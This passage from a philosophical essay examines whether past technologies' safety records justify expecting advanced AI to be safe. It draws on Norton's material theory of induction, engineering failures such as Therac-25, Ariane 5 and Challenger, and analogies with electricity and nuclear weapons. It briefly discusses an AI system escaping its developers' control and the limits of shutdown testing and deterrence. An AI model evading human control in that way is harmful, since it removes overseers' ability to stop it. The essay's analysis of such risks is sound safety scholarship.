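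A defender of counting might reply that we learn about causes by counting too. *Physical, Empirical, and Conditional Inductive Possibility* (2025) reports Norton's view that material postulates often come from earlier successful inductions. But with technology, those earlier inductions draw on much better evidence than the safety record, which contains no catastrophes to compare with the safe cases. Boilers have exploded many times, both before and after governments required inspections, so investigators can measure how much difference inspections made. This teaches them about protection against ordinary accidents, but not whether the same protection would work against a global catastrophe.

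Agreement on the facts may not end a dispute. *The Facts of the Matter* (2022), which is sympathetic to Norton's pluralism, objects that the main controversies about induction concern its proper standards and aims, and asks for an account of how those should depend on the case. Chemists can accept a principle with a few exceptions, because a salt that crystallizes unexpectedly only means correcting a textbook. A principle about technological safety that failed one time in a hundred would be much less acceptable, even to people who agreed on the failure rate.

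### Harman and the best explanation

In a 1965 article, translated into Spanish as *Inferencia a la mejor explicación*, Harman argues that enumerative induction is not a legitimate form of inference in its own right. He thinks that whenever it seems to work, the reasoner is really inferring the best explanation of the evidence. *Harman and Inference to the Best Explanation* calls the article one of the most influential on this kind of reasoning.

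Suppose a mountain road has had no accidents for ten years. If the best explanation is that engineers built it well, a driver can expect a safe trip. But if the road was closed for those ten years, the record gives the driver no reason to expect one. On Harman's account, a person who infers from the safety record of past technologies that AI will be safe must first explain the record and then ask whether the explanation extends to AI. The record has several possible explanations. People may have controlled dangerous technologies well, few technologies may have been powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, or people may have been lucky. Only the first explanation gives much reason to expect a powerful new technology to be safe, and only if people can control that technology too.

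Norton accepts that scientists infer explanations but denies that this gives them a universal rule, because background facts determine what counts as a good explanation. He imagines a controlled study in which prayer appears to heal patients. A theist might infer that God intervened, whereas an atheist would suspect a flaw in the experiment. People who disagree about what AI is may likewise disagree about what best explains the safety of other machines. Someone who thinks of AI as a tool may find good engineering a sufficient explanation, while someone who thinks of it as an agent may think the machines were safe because they had no plans of their own.

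### Aflatoxin in animals and people

Even when we can explain past cases, we still need to show that the explanation applies to a different one. The philosopher Daniel Steel proposed a method for this, called comparative process tracing. *Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi 2019) describes it using Steel's example of aflatoxin B1, a poison produced by mold on spoiled food.

Experiments had shown that aflatoxin B1 causes cancer in several animal species, though its effects varied greatly because the species metabolize it differently. People exposed to it had higher rates of liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, a major cause of the disease, so scientists could not simply attribute the extra cases to aflatoxin. They needed to know whether it acted in people as it did in the animals.

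The process in animals can be written as a chain, where C is exposure, Y is cancer, and the letters between them are the stages of metabolism:

C → X → A → Z → B → E → Y.

Suppose animals and people are most likely to differ at Z and E, and exposure can cause cancer only by way of E. Steel calls a stage like E a bottleneck. Scientists can then compare animals and people at E and skip the earlier stages. If exposure changes E in people as it does in animals, either the earlier stages are alike or their differences do not stop the effect. Scientists could study parts of the process in human cell cultures, without giving anyone aflatoxin.

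The method suits some questions about AI. To kill people with an engineered pathogen, attackers must design it, obtain materials, produce it and release it. AI may make the design much easier. If every attacker still needs the same materials and governments control them well, we can compare past and future attacks at that stage without predicting how good AI will become at design. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument for tightening controls on biological materials has roughly this form. It would fail if a design needed only common ingredients.

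Steel's method can show that a cause makes some difference in the new case, but not how large the difference is. *What's (Successful) Extrapolation?* (Khosrowi 2021) distinguishes three questions about an intervention in a new population: whether it will have any effect, whether it will have a similar effect, and exactly how large the effect will be. More precise answers usually require stronger assumptions and more evidence.

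His earlier article shows why, with an example about class sizes. Suppose that making classes smaller raises test scores by

b + g × W,

where W is the quality of the teachers, b is the effect that does not depend on teachers, and g is how much better teachers add to it. If b is 2, g is 3 and W is 1, scores rise by 5 points. In a district where W is only 0.5, we would predict 3.5 points. But this assumes that g is the same in both districts, and if it were 0 in the second, scores would rise by only 2 points. Human supervision of machines may raise the same difficulty. We may know that an AI system gives its operators less time to react than a power plant does, but we would also need to know how quickly supervision becomes less effective as the time shrinks.

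### The extrapolator's circle

Steel designed his method to avoid what philosophers call the extrapolator's circle. To extrapolate from one population to another, we must know that they are similar enough. But if we study the second population closely enough to be sure of this, we may learn the answer from it directly. In the simplest case, X causes Y in animals by way of Z. If we show that X causes Z in people and that Z causes Y in people, we already know that X causes Y in people, and the animal experiments are redundant.

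Steel answers that, for aflatoxin, scientists need to check only part of the human process, and the animal experiments supply the rest. Khosrowi notes that Julian Reiss has questioned whether the aflatoxin research really avoided the circle. In his 2021 article, Khosrowi develops the problem into what he calls the extrapolator's bind. The extra evidence must be realistic to obtain, and it must not make the original evidence redundant.

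This problem is especially serious for arguments from past technologies to advanced AI. The surest way to learn whether people could control an advanced AI system would be to build one and see, but they might lose control and learn the answer too late. If they kept control, they would no longer need the evidence from past technologies. Past cases are useful only to someone who has partial evidence about AI, enough to show that a particular protection would work as it did before but not enough to show directly whether people could control the system.

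### Bed nets and systems that nobody has built

Scientists studying aflatoxin had already observed both exposure and cancer in people, and wanted to know whether one had caused the other. Khosrowi calls this attributive extrapolation. Governments more often want to know what a policy will do in a place that has never tried it, which he calls predictive extrapolation. His main objection to Steel's method is that it helps much less with predictive extrapolation if researchers rely on statistics from that place.

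His example is insecticide-treated bed nets, which reduce malaria only if people hang them properly. In some places people have used them for fishing instead. Before a government distributes nets in a new region, nobody there has one, so statistics from the region can't show whether people who receive nets will hang them, or whether those who do will get less malaria.

Researchers could also test the insecticide on local mosquitoes, which checks part of the process without distributing any nets. They could ask people what they would do with a net, or ask experts who know the region. Khosrowi warns that such answers can be unreliable, because people may overestimate how well they would follow instructions, fail to foresee an effect, or have a reason to mislead the researchers. He still thinks this is better than assuming the two places are alike.

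Predicting the effects of advanced AI is harder than predicting those of bed nets in a new region, because the region's mosquitoes and people already exist and the AI system does not. Researchers can test insecticide on the kind of mosquito found in the region. They can also test a shutdown procedure on today's models, but those models may differ from advanced AI in ways that matter for shutdown.

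The human part of the process is easier to study, because AI companies, regulators and armed forces already exist. Asking companies how they would respond to a dangerous model is much like asking villagers about nets, except that companies have a stronger motive to sound reassuring. Their past conduct is better evidence. The Hugging Face break-in is a reason to doubt any prediction that assumes companies will use every protection they have.

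### Inductions without a known cause

People who rely on counting can reply that some inductions seem reasonable even when nobody knows of a fact that licenses them. In *Hume, Norton, and Induction Without Rules*, Kelly (2010) accepts Norton's account of bismuth and says he trusts the *Wall Street Journal* more than the *National Enquirer* because he knows something about newspapers. But he says many philosophers would trace such judgments to more general principles of reasoning. He cites Marc Lange, who collected cases from astronomy and ecology in which scientists with very little theory rightly expected a pattern to continue.

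Kelly also argues that Norton's theory leads to a regress. If every induction requires prior knowledge of a material postulate, and people learn these postulates by induction, it is hard to see how anyone could have made the first induction. Norton had already suggested that the chain of justifications might end harmlessly in facts of experience. Kelly doubts this, because a fact that licenses a step beyond observation seems itself to go beyond observation. His objection is serious for a complete theory of knowledge, but it matters less for arguments about AI, because the people making them already know a great deal about machines and institutions.

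Dawid (2015), in *Turning Norton's Dome Against Material Induction*, argues against the theory using a thought experiment that Norton invented. A small mass rests on top of a perfectly smooth dome with a particular shape. Newton's equations allow the mass to stay there forever or to start sliding at any moment, in any direction, without a push, and they give no probabilities for these outcomes. Dawid imagines a hundred such domes on which the mass always starts to slide after exactly 16.8 seconds. It seems reasonable to expect the same on the next dome, though nothing in known physics justifies that expectation.

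Norton answers in his book *The Material Theory of Induction* by comparing the domes to a roulette wheel that has landed on black twenty times in a row, which has a chance of about one in a million if we ignore the green pockets. A gambler certain that the wheel is fair should treat the run as a coincidence and expect black half the time on the next spin. A gambler who suspects a hidden cheating device may expect black again, but then the suspected device licenses the prediction. Similarly, someone certain that Newton's equations cover everything relevant to the domes should treat the 16.8 seconds as a coincidence, and someone who is not certain must suspect some further cause.

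Peden, in *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?*, defends Norton but rejects this comparison. The gambler knows the probabilities of a fair wheel, but the physics of the dome gives none, so a person who trusts the physics could still learn from the run. Peden takes the missing fact from the mathematics of sampling. Over 99 percent of all possible samples of 20,000 trials match the whole set of trials to within one percentage point, so we can expect ours to match too, unless we know of something that made it unrepresentative. He also assumes that sliding after 16.8 seconds is a projectable property, unlike grue.

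Peden's defense gives the counting argument about AI little support. The guarantee is far weaker for samples as small as the 24 general-purpose technologies. In the least favorable case, where half of a very large population has the property, only about 94 percent of such samples match the population to within 20 percentage points. The sample also comes entirely from before advanced AI, which is a specific reason to suspect that it is unrepresentative. The property must also be projectable, and the main dispute is whether to project "safe" or "safe while people operate it".

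Norton's gambler may be a better analogy. Someone who cannot say why past technologies were safe may reasonably suspect that something protected people, much as the gambler suspects a cheating device after twenty blacks. But if the casino brings out a new wheel, the gambler cannot tell from the old wheel's results whether the new one has the device too.

### Five tests for a protective mechanism

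These arguments suggest five questions for anyone who claims that a protective mechanism kept past technologies safe and will keep advanced AI safe too.

1. **Is the cause identified?** The claim should name a process that people can observe working or failing. Boiler inspection is such a process, and "human ingenuity" is too vague to be one.
2. **Did safety depend on it?** Without the mechanism, harm should have been much more likely to become catastrophic.
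3. **Is it present in the new case?** The people, incentives and physical conditions that made the mechanism work should still exist.
4. **Is it strong enough for the new hazard?** A mechanism that copes with rare and slow failures may not cope with frequent or fast ones.
5. **Can the hazard go round it?** The mechanism should cover every route to catastrophe, as a bottleneck does.

The second test excludes more history than people might expect. Boiler inspections made steamboats safer, but an exploding boiler could never have killed a large share of humanity, even without inspections. Steamboats are therefore good evidence that regulation reduces accidents and almost no evidence that it prevents global catastrophes. Better evidence comes from the few technologies that could have caused one, such as nuclear weapons. The scarcity of plutonium, which Bostrom stresses, does well on the first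 two tests but fails the third, because AI systems can be built without plutonium.

The fourth test is separate from the third because a mechanism that works equally well on two technologies could protect people from one and fail to protect them from the other. Suppose that a mechanism has a 95 percent chance of stopping each potentially catastrophic failure, independently of the others. The chance that it stops all of them is 77 percent if there are five such failures, but only 8 percent if there are fifty.

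Bed nets illustrate the fifth test because they do not protect people from mosquitoes that bite outdoors in the evening. Slow diffusion has a similar gap, since attackers do not have to wait for a technology to spread before they use it.

A mechanism has to pass all five tests, so moderate doubts about each one add up. If it has an 80 percent chance of passing each test, given that it passed the earlier ones, it has only about a 33 percent chance of passing all five. If it fails any test, the argument fails, but AI could still be safe for some other reason. A second mechanism with the same chance would raise the probability that at least one passes all five to about 55 percent, if the two were independent. Human control, slow diffusion and correctable failure probably aren't independent, since a very fast AI system would leave people less time both to intervene and to learn from its failures.

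## Engineering records that failed when conditions changed

Engineers often reuse a part because it has worked well before. They usually know much more about that part than anyone knows about why technologies in general have been safe, yet they can still overlook what its safety depended on. In four well-known cases, people relied on past experience that no longer applied because conditions had changed. These cases show how a protective mechanism can pass some of the five tests but fail the test of whether it is still present. They were chosen because they failed, so they can't show how often such reliance goes wrong.

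### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with electrons or X-rays. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) traces the accidents partly to software that the machine's maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, had adapted from earlier machines. One of the software errors was also in the Therac-20, where it had injured nobody.

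The Therac-20's designers added a computer to an older machine that hospitals already used without one, and they kept its safety hardware. At the University of Chicago, fuses and breakers on a Therac-20 tripped up to three times a week when new students were using it, then not at all for months. After a software error killed patients on the Therac-25, the physicist Frank Borger found that the students had triggered the same error by editing treatment settings in unusual ways. On the Therac-20, separate circuits kept the beam off, so the error was only a nuisance.

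AECL left much of this hardware out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. It excluded programming errors from its 1983 safety analysis on the grounds that extensive testing, some of it on treatment machines in the field, had reduced them. It estimated the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, but did not justify the figure.

In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, mistakenly typed "x" for X-rays and quickly changed it to "e" for electrons. The software took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets, and a correction made during that time could leave some settings unchanged. X-ray treatment needs a beam about a hundred times as strong as electron treatment does, because equipment in the beam's path absorbs much of it. The patient should have received 180 rads and probably received at least 16,500. He died five months later. In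 April the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died within three weeks.

The hospital had treated more than 500 people on the machine over two years before the first of these accidents. Operators became more likely to trigger the error as they gained experience, because it occurred only when someone typed fast. The hospital's physicist had to practice before he could type fast enough to reproduce it.

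AECL's account of the machine's history was also misleading. In February 1986 it told a hospital in Yakima, Washington, that there had apparently been no similar injuries, although it had investigated one in Hamilton, Ontario, seven months earlier. The Yakima staff had trusted AECL's claim that modifications after the Hamilton injury had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer, even though AECL had never established what caused that injury.

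In 1987 AECL recalled the Therac-25 machines and added hardware safeguards. Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is a property of a whole system, so software that was safe in one machine may be dangerous in another. Engineers have only partly absorbed this lesson. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written thirty years later, Leveson observes that software often controls the hardware backups that engineers still use.

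### Ariane 5

On June 4, 1996, the first Ariane 5, a European rocket, broke up less than a minute after liftoff. Its guidance units, which measured its orientation and movement, ran nearly the same software as those on Ariane 4, where this failure had never occurred.

The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the fault to a function that aligned the guidance unit before launch. On Ariane 4, engineers had let this function run for about 40 seconds into flight so that they could restart the countdown quickly after a late hold, which they did once, in 1989. During those seconds, it kept calculating a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed, which the software converted to a 16-bit signed integer with a maximum value of 32,767.

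The engineers knew that seven variables might exceed their limits. They protected four and left three unprotected, including this one, partly to limit the computer's workload. They thought these three either could not physically get too large or had a wide margin. They were right about Ariane 4, which could not build up enough horizontal speed in 40 seconds to exceed the limit.

Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4. A number related to that speed grew too large for the guidance software, and the guidance computer shut down. The backup unit ran identical software and had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. A backup protects a rocket from a random fault in one unit, but not from a design error in both. The main computer then treated diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, and air pressure tore the rocket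 apart.

Ariane 5 did not need the alignment function. The board presumed that engineers had kept it because they thought it unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4. That is often sensible, but in Norton's terms, a fact about Ariane 4's trajectory licensed their confidence, and Ariane 5 flew a different trajectory.

Nobody had tested the guidance unit on a simulated Ariane 5 trajectory. In 1992 the project had decided to leave the real units out of its full simulations, partly because it considered them already qualified. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board thought that including them could have exposed the failure before launch. It advised engineers to identify every implicit assumption in the flight software about its input values. Furniss reported in *Flight International* that the new measures could cost up to $320 million.

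### Challenger

By January 1986 the space shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. On some of those flights, hot gas had eroded or leaked past the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the solid-fuel boosters. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that managers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, overlooked the fault in the joint, then failed to fix it, and finally accepted it as a flight risk.

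In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman describes how officials used the earlier flights as evidence of safety. Engineers had designed the rings not to erode, but on one flight gas eroded a ring to a depth of a third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only after being cut one full radius deep, so officials said they had a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, the bridge has no safety factor.

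Nobody understood what had kept the erosion shallow. The erosion varied between flights and between joints. NASA predicted it with a curve fitted to data on a similar material, and some of those data points were twice as high as the curve.

Challenger launched on January 28, 1986, in much colder weather than any earlier shuttle. Thiokol, the booster contractor, had at first advised in writing against launching below 53°F, and its engineers kept objecting after their managers reversed that advice. According to the Presidential Commission, the people who made the final decision knew about neither the written advice nor the engineers' continued objections. The seals in a joint of the right booster failed, and all seven astronauts died.

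Feynman compared relying on the shuttle's earlier safe flights to taking comfort from the first shot in Russian roulette. There were also too few flights to settle how dangerous the shuttle was. Engineers put the chance of losing one at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, and managers at 1 in 100,000. If the engineers were right, there was a 79 percent chance of 24 flights without a loss. NASA would have needed about 300,000 safe flights to rule out a risk above 1 in 100,000 with 95 percent confidence from safe flights alone. The damaged rings were much more informative than the safe landings, because they showed that the joint was not working as designed.

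### Uranium in 1940

The reassurance about uranium came with a good explanation, so it is a warning for people who argue from causes as well as for those who argue from the number of past safe cases. Physicists had recently learned that a uranium atom releases neutrons when it splits, and that these neutrons might split other atoms in a chain reaction. Some people feared that the uranium samples at Columbia University could blow up New York.

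In *Don't Worry—It Can't Happen*, Harrington (1940) told readers of *Scientific American* why physicists were not afraid. A French team under Frédéric Joliot-Curie had submerged uranium oxide in ordinary water and found that the chain reaction died out, because most of the neutrons moved too fast to split more atoms. The team cautioned that this might be true only of its own experiment, but Harrington reported that most scientists thought it was very likely true in general. The press was not unanimous, and that February *Science News* published *Long-Sought Chain Reaction in Fission of Uranium Found* (1940).

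Anders Sandberg's blog post *Don't Worry* explains how engineers changed the conditions. They could slow the neutrons with a material called a moderator, which made a reactor possible, or use a form of uranium or plutonium that fast neutrons could split, which made a bomb possible. The physicist Otto Frisch had published a similar reassurance but reconsidered it in early 1940. He and Rudolf Peierls then calculated that a few kilograms of separated uranium-235 might be enough for a bomb. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction in December 1942, and the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945.

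According to Sandberg, an argument from known conditions could work if nobody can change those conditions, if the result extends smoothly to new ones, or if the thing that is impossible is relevant to the risk. The last seems to be needed in every case. For example, even if AI will always make some things up, it could still be dangerous, since people make things up too.

He compares Harrington's article to claims that any process of AI self-improvement will die out because AI is too unreliable. The comparison can't show that those claims are false, but it is a reason to ask who is trying to change the conditions. AECL and the Ariane engineers removed a source of safety without realizing it, whereas physicists looking for a chain reaction were trying to overcome the obstacle that made uranium seem safe. Like the physicists, AI companies are trying to overcome the obstacle, in their case unreliability,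 so today's unreliability is a poor reason to expect safety later.

### When engineers trust operating history

Investigators rarely study reused parts that keep working in a new machine, so accident reports make reuse look less reliable than it is. Engineers in many fields accept operating history as evidence under certain conditions.

Feynman himself used past records to estimate failure rates. A safety officer had studied nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights and found that 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature designs, because the total included the first flights of new rockets. He also estimated the reliability of the shuttle's main engines, which had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of operation, but only three times in the second half. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one new surprise. A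 mission used each engine for about 500 seconds, so this came to 1 in 500 per engine per mission. These records were useful because they included failures and covered machines similar to those he wanted to judge.

Feynman also described a US Federal Aviation Administration rule for aircraft engines. An engine could run for a given time only if two sample engines had run for twice as long without failure, and a cracked turbine blade counted as a failure even if it had not broken. NASA adopted the rule for the shuttle but gradually weakened it until only a completely broken blade counted as a failure. By that definition, no engine had ever failed.

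IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, calls a component "proven in use" if its operating history shows that dangerous design faults are sufficiently unlikely. The component must have a clearly specified and limited function, and the history must concern a specific configuration. The earlier conditions of use must be the same as the new ones or similar enough, and the manufacturer must show through analysis and testing that any differences leave such faults sufficiently unlikely. The history counts only if people reliably detected and reported failures. Ariane 5's guidance software would have failed the requirement about conditions of use, and the Therac-25's software would have failed both that requirement and the one about reporting.

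The US Air Force had a similar requirement for companies that built its space systems. Leveson and Turner write that a company had to report safety-related failures from tests and earlier missions, including those of other systems with similar hardware, and say what it had done to prevent a repeat. If the design or operating limits changed after approval, it had to update the report with every change that affected safety. They thought the full program impractical for commercial products, but suggested that governments could require manufacturers to give users similar information.

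### Earlier versions of an AI model

AI developers face the same problem whenever they update a model. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* includes an inductive argument from the safety of earlier versions. That argument depends on representative tests, and the paper adds that even with such tests, induction cannot guarantee future behavior.

The paper also says that records of past use should be recent, authentic and traceable to a particular version of the system. Traceability matters because many companies build products on models that another company maintains and may change without notice. A hospital might have a year of good experience with a version that has since been replaced.

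According to the paper, developers who update a system should follow a formal change procedure, compare the new version with the old one on safety benchmarks, and keep monitoring it against limits set beforehand. But at most a tenth of the 112 studies it reviewed linked their safety claims to monitoring and oversight after release.

In the comparison, developers look for a statistically significant decline in safety, which a small test can easily miss. Suppose the old model gave a dangerous answer once in 10,000 conversations and the new one does so once in 1,000. In a test of 1,000 conversations, the new model has a 37 percent chance of giving no dangerous answers.

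Developers who argue by analogy infer that a system is safe because it resembles one that has been safe. They need to make a careful case that the two are similar in the ways that matter. The paper's example is a medical diagnostic tool that has a new interface but shares its model architecture and core safety features with one that hospitals have used safely for two years. This may be a good argument, but the Therac-25 shows why someone should still test the interface. Before AECL sold the machine, operators complained that retyping treatment data took too long, so AECL let them copy it by pressing a single key. Leveson and Turner report that this change contributed to several of the accidents, though they considered the interface a side issue compared with the software's design.

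Benchmark scores can also miss an improvement in performance, the kind of change that destroyed Ariane 5. Earlier models may have been safe partly because they could not carry out a complicated attack, much as Ariane 4 could not build up enough horizontal speed to crash its guidance computer. *A Structured Approach* separates the claim that a system is incapable of serious harm from the claim that it is at least as safe as its predecessor, and each needs its own evidence. A developer who relies on the safety of earlier versions should therefore state what those versions could not do and test whether the new one can do it.

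## How far analogies between AI and past technologies hold

People who argue about advanced AI often compare it with very different things, such as electricity, nuclear weapons or a new species. They reason by analogy, arguing that since two things are alike in some respects, a further feature of one is probably shared by the other. Philosophers call the familiar thing the source and the unfamiliar one the target. An argument from analogy can use a single past case, so nobody has to decide which cases to count, but people still need a way to tell good comparisons from bad ones.

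### Hesse's causal condition

In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have living things on them because, like Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes his argument using terms that the philosopher Mary Hesse adopted from the economist John Maynard Keynes. The positive analogy is the set of features that the source (Earth) and the target (the other planets) are known to share, and the negative analogy is the set of known differences. The neutral analogy is the set of features of the source that the target may or may not have. Reid's conclusion falls in the neutral analogy, since nobody knew whether other planets had life.

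Mill thought that if two things agree in nine of their ten known properties, there is a 0.9 probability that they share any other. Applying this rule requires a way to count properties, which nobody has, and people making a case tend to list the similarities that help them. More similarity can also weaken an argument. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars resembles Antarctica more closely today than it did 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer. But cold hinders life, so the comparison supports life on ancient Mars better than life on Mars today.

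Hesse therefore required a causal link between the shared features and the inferred one. Norton's *Analogy* (2011) quotes her example of inferring that there are people on the Moon because there are people on Earth. The argument is strong if the features that Earth and the Moon share helped to bring about human life here, and weak if the Moon's differences would tend to prevent it. It fails because the Moon has no air, and the roundness it shares with Earth is irrelevant to whether people live there.

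She also rejected any analogy whose target is known to lack something essential to the source. Physicists once treated heat as a fluid, but they found that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that what is essential depends on the conclusion being drawn. Thinking of heat as a fluid can still teach someone a good deal about how it spreads along a metal bar.

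Her causal condition may also be too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve features that lightning shared with laboratory electricity, including the color of its light and its crooked path. He inferred that metal points would attract lightning as they attracted electricity, although he knew of no cause connecting this attraction with the twelve features. He was right, but he concluded only that someone should do the experiment, which is a sensible use of a weak analogy when the experiment is safe.

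### Bartha's articulation model

In the philosopher Paul Bartha's articulation model, an advocate of an analogy first states exactly what connects the relevant features in the source. A critic then looks for any part of that connection that fails in the target.

For example, of all rectangles with the same perimeter, the square has the largest area. If the sides are x and y, a fixed perimeter means that x + y equals some constant c. The area is then

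x(c − x),

which is greatest when x = c/2, and that makes the rectangle a square. This proof uses a formula for perimeter, a formula for area and a theorem about finding maximums. Boxes have a counterpart of each, so it is reasonable to guess that of all boxes with the same total edge length, the cube has the largest volume. Rectangles and boxes differ in many other ways, but those differences don't matter because the proof does not use them.

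Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, requires that at least one of the critical factors, meaning those that the connection depends on, be present in the target and that none be known to be absent. If an argument meets both requirements, its conclusion is worth investigating. The requirements are easy to meet, because a factor that nobody has checked does not count against the argument. Nobody has built advanced AI, so an argument that it will be safe could meet them largely because of what people don't yet know.

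### The fact behind an analogy

Norton thinks that whenever an analogy justifies a conclusion, the justification comes from a fact about both cases. His main example in *The Material Theory of Induction* is Galileo's discovery of mountains on the Moon. In 1610 Galileo saw points of light in the dark part of the Moon, just ahead of the advancing sunlight. The points grew and joined the bright part, much as sunlight on Earth reaches mountain peaks before it spreads to the plains. He inferred that the Moon had mountains and calculated that the highest rose about four miles.

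Norton points out that the Earth matters very little to Galileo's inference about heights on the Moon. Sunlight travels in straight lines and casts shadows on both bodies, so Galileo could work out the heights with simple geometry. A person's head turning beside a lantern would have served as well as the Earth. The Moon also has depressions that look like seas, but they contain no water. Inferring water there from the Earth's seas would use the same source and target, but no fact about the two bodies ensured that water would fill low ground on each.

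Engineers study some analogies in the way Norton recommends. They often need to know how quickly a fluid in a pipe gives up heat to the walls, which is hard to measure, whereas they can easily find the friction from the drop in pressure. The Reynolds analogy relates the two by the equation

f/8 = St,

where f measures friction and St, the Stanton number, measures heat transfer. To find out how good the analogy was, engineers made measurements. It is roughly right for gases in turbulent flow, but fails for liquids and for any fluid that flows smoothly.

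Bartha agrees that Norton's account works for Galileo and the Reynolds analogy, but argues that it fits only some analogies. In other cases, people use an analogy to look for a common fact they have not yet found. Nineteenth-century physicists knew that glowing hydrogen gives off light only at certain frequencies. Some of them suspected that atoms vibrate like tuning forks, so they searched for whole-number ratios between the frequencies. They were testing this idea and had no separate evidence for it. It was wrong, but Bartha thinks it was plausible enough to pursue.

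Norton (2020), in *Author's Responses*, answers that the physicists' inference was a fallacy because it depended on something that was not true. He says a scientist does not have to be able to state the fact that an inference depends on, but there must be one. He accepts that Bartha's approach could help people search for good analogies.

Bartha mostly asks which ideas deserve investigation, while Norton mostly asks what justifies believing them. An analogy with a past technology may be a good reason to study some feature of AI even if nobody can yet name a fact that covers both. But a government that intends to rely on AI being safe needs the stronger support that Norton describes.

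### Two conclusions from electricity

One could infer from the history of electricity that AI will raise productivity slowly, or that it will cause no global catastrophe. Set out in Hesse's way, the comparison looks like this:

| | Electricity | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Positive analogy | Useful in most industries | Useful in most industries |
| Negative analogy | Makes no plans | Makes plans and acts on them |
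| Negative analogy | Does most of its harm near the current | Can do harm anywhere it has a connection |
| Neutral analogy | Firms gained little until they reorganized | Unknown |
| Neutral analogy | Large productivity gains took decades | Unknown |
| Neutral analogy | Caused no global catastrophe | Unknown |

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI's effect on productivity with that of electric power. Before electric power raised productivity, factory owners had to redesign their factories, organize work differently and train people in new ways. Crucially, they could work out these changes only by trial and error. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same with AI because much of an organization's knowledge is not written down, so each organization may have to learn separately.

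*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a possible difference. When machines replaced muscle power, people turned to work that used their brains, but they may have nothing similar to turn to when machines replace brain power as well. Electric motors also could not plan a new factory layout, but advanced AI might, which could make reorganization much faster. Nobody knows that it will, so the argument about productivity passes Bartha's tests. Researchers can also check it as they would the Reynolds analogy, by measuring how long firms take to benefit from AI.

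None of this supports the conclusion about catastrophe. If factory owners had made all those changes in a single year, productivity would have risen sooner and more workers might have died of electric shocks, but humanity would not have been in danger. Slow reorganization therefore can't explain why electricity never caused a global catastrophe. A more likely explanation is that electricity mostly injures people who touch a live wire or are close to a fire it starts, and that it can't plan in ways that would make the damage worse. Both factors are in the negative analogy. The argument therefore fails Bartha's test, so electricity gives little reason to think AI is safe, though this failure doesn't show that AI is dangerous.

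The newsletter post *AI is Not Normal Technology* grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labor market will be unrecognizable in 2035. But it argues that the question that matters is whether AI will change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did. Evidence about the labor market does not settle that question.

### Nuclear weapons

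People usually compare AI with nuclear weapons as a warning. Leading AI researchers signed a letter ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024), and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, proposed an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency. But the comparison could also be reassuring, since nuclear weapons have not caused a global catastrophe. Someone making that argument would be relying on a shared feature, great destructive power in the hands of rival states, and would have to explain what has kept that power in check.

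Deterrence is one mechanism that might carry over from nuclear weapons to AI. Nuclear powers hold back because their rivals could retaliate. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, describes a similar proposal for AI called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each power could attack its rivals' essential AI infrastructure, so none would dare to seek dominance through superintelligence. This might restrain governments that fear reprisals, but it would do little about an AI system that had escaped its developers' control, because the threat works only if the governments it targets can still stop the system.

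The other candidate is the scarcity of fissile material. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* objects that people can copy and share technical knowledge indefinitely, whereas nuclear technology depends on finite raw materials found in certain places. Several proposals that Hatz reviews treat advanced chips as the scarce ingredient and would have governments control their supply. This is a reasonable reply as long as the most capable systems need many such chips. But the AI Frontiers article doubts that chips will remain a constraint if adding computing power stops producing rapid progress. Better methods might also let developers use fewer chips, whereas a nuclear bomb needs fissile material however well it is designed.

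Critics of the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons also say that AI has uses throughout the economy, that governments would find it hard to detect, and that private companies do much of the research. Hatz replies that many uses of the analogy don't require close similarity. One of her examples is the Baruch Plan, a proposal after the Second World War to put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and some researchers infer that countries will reject an AI agreement that locks in a rival's lead. This lesson depends on how governments treat their rivals, not on how similar the technologies are. Her reply is convincing for lessons of that kind, but it doesn't support the inference that we will survive AI because we have survived nuclear weapons. That inference requires the causes of our survival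 to apply to AI too.

*Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research center at Stanford, calls the analogy between AI and nuclear war "misleadingly simple" and suggests nuclear winter instead, in which harm spreads through global systems in complex and uncertain ways. Nobody has lived through a nuclear winter, so this comparison may help people imagine the danger but provides no past experience of surviving it.

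### Nuclear power

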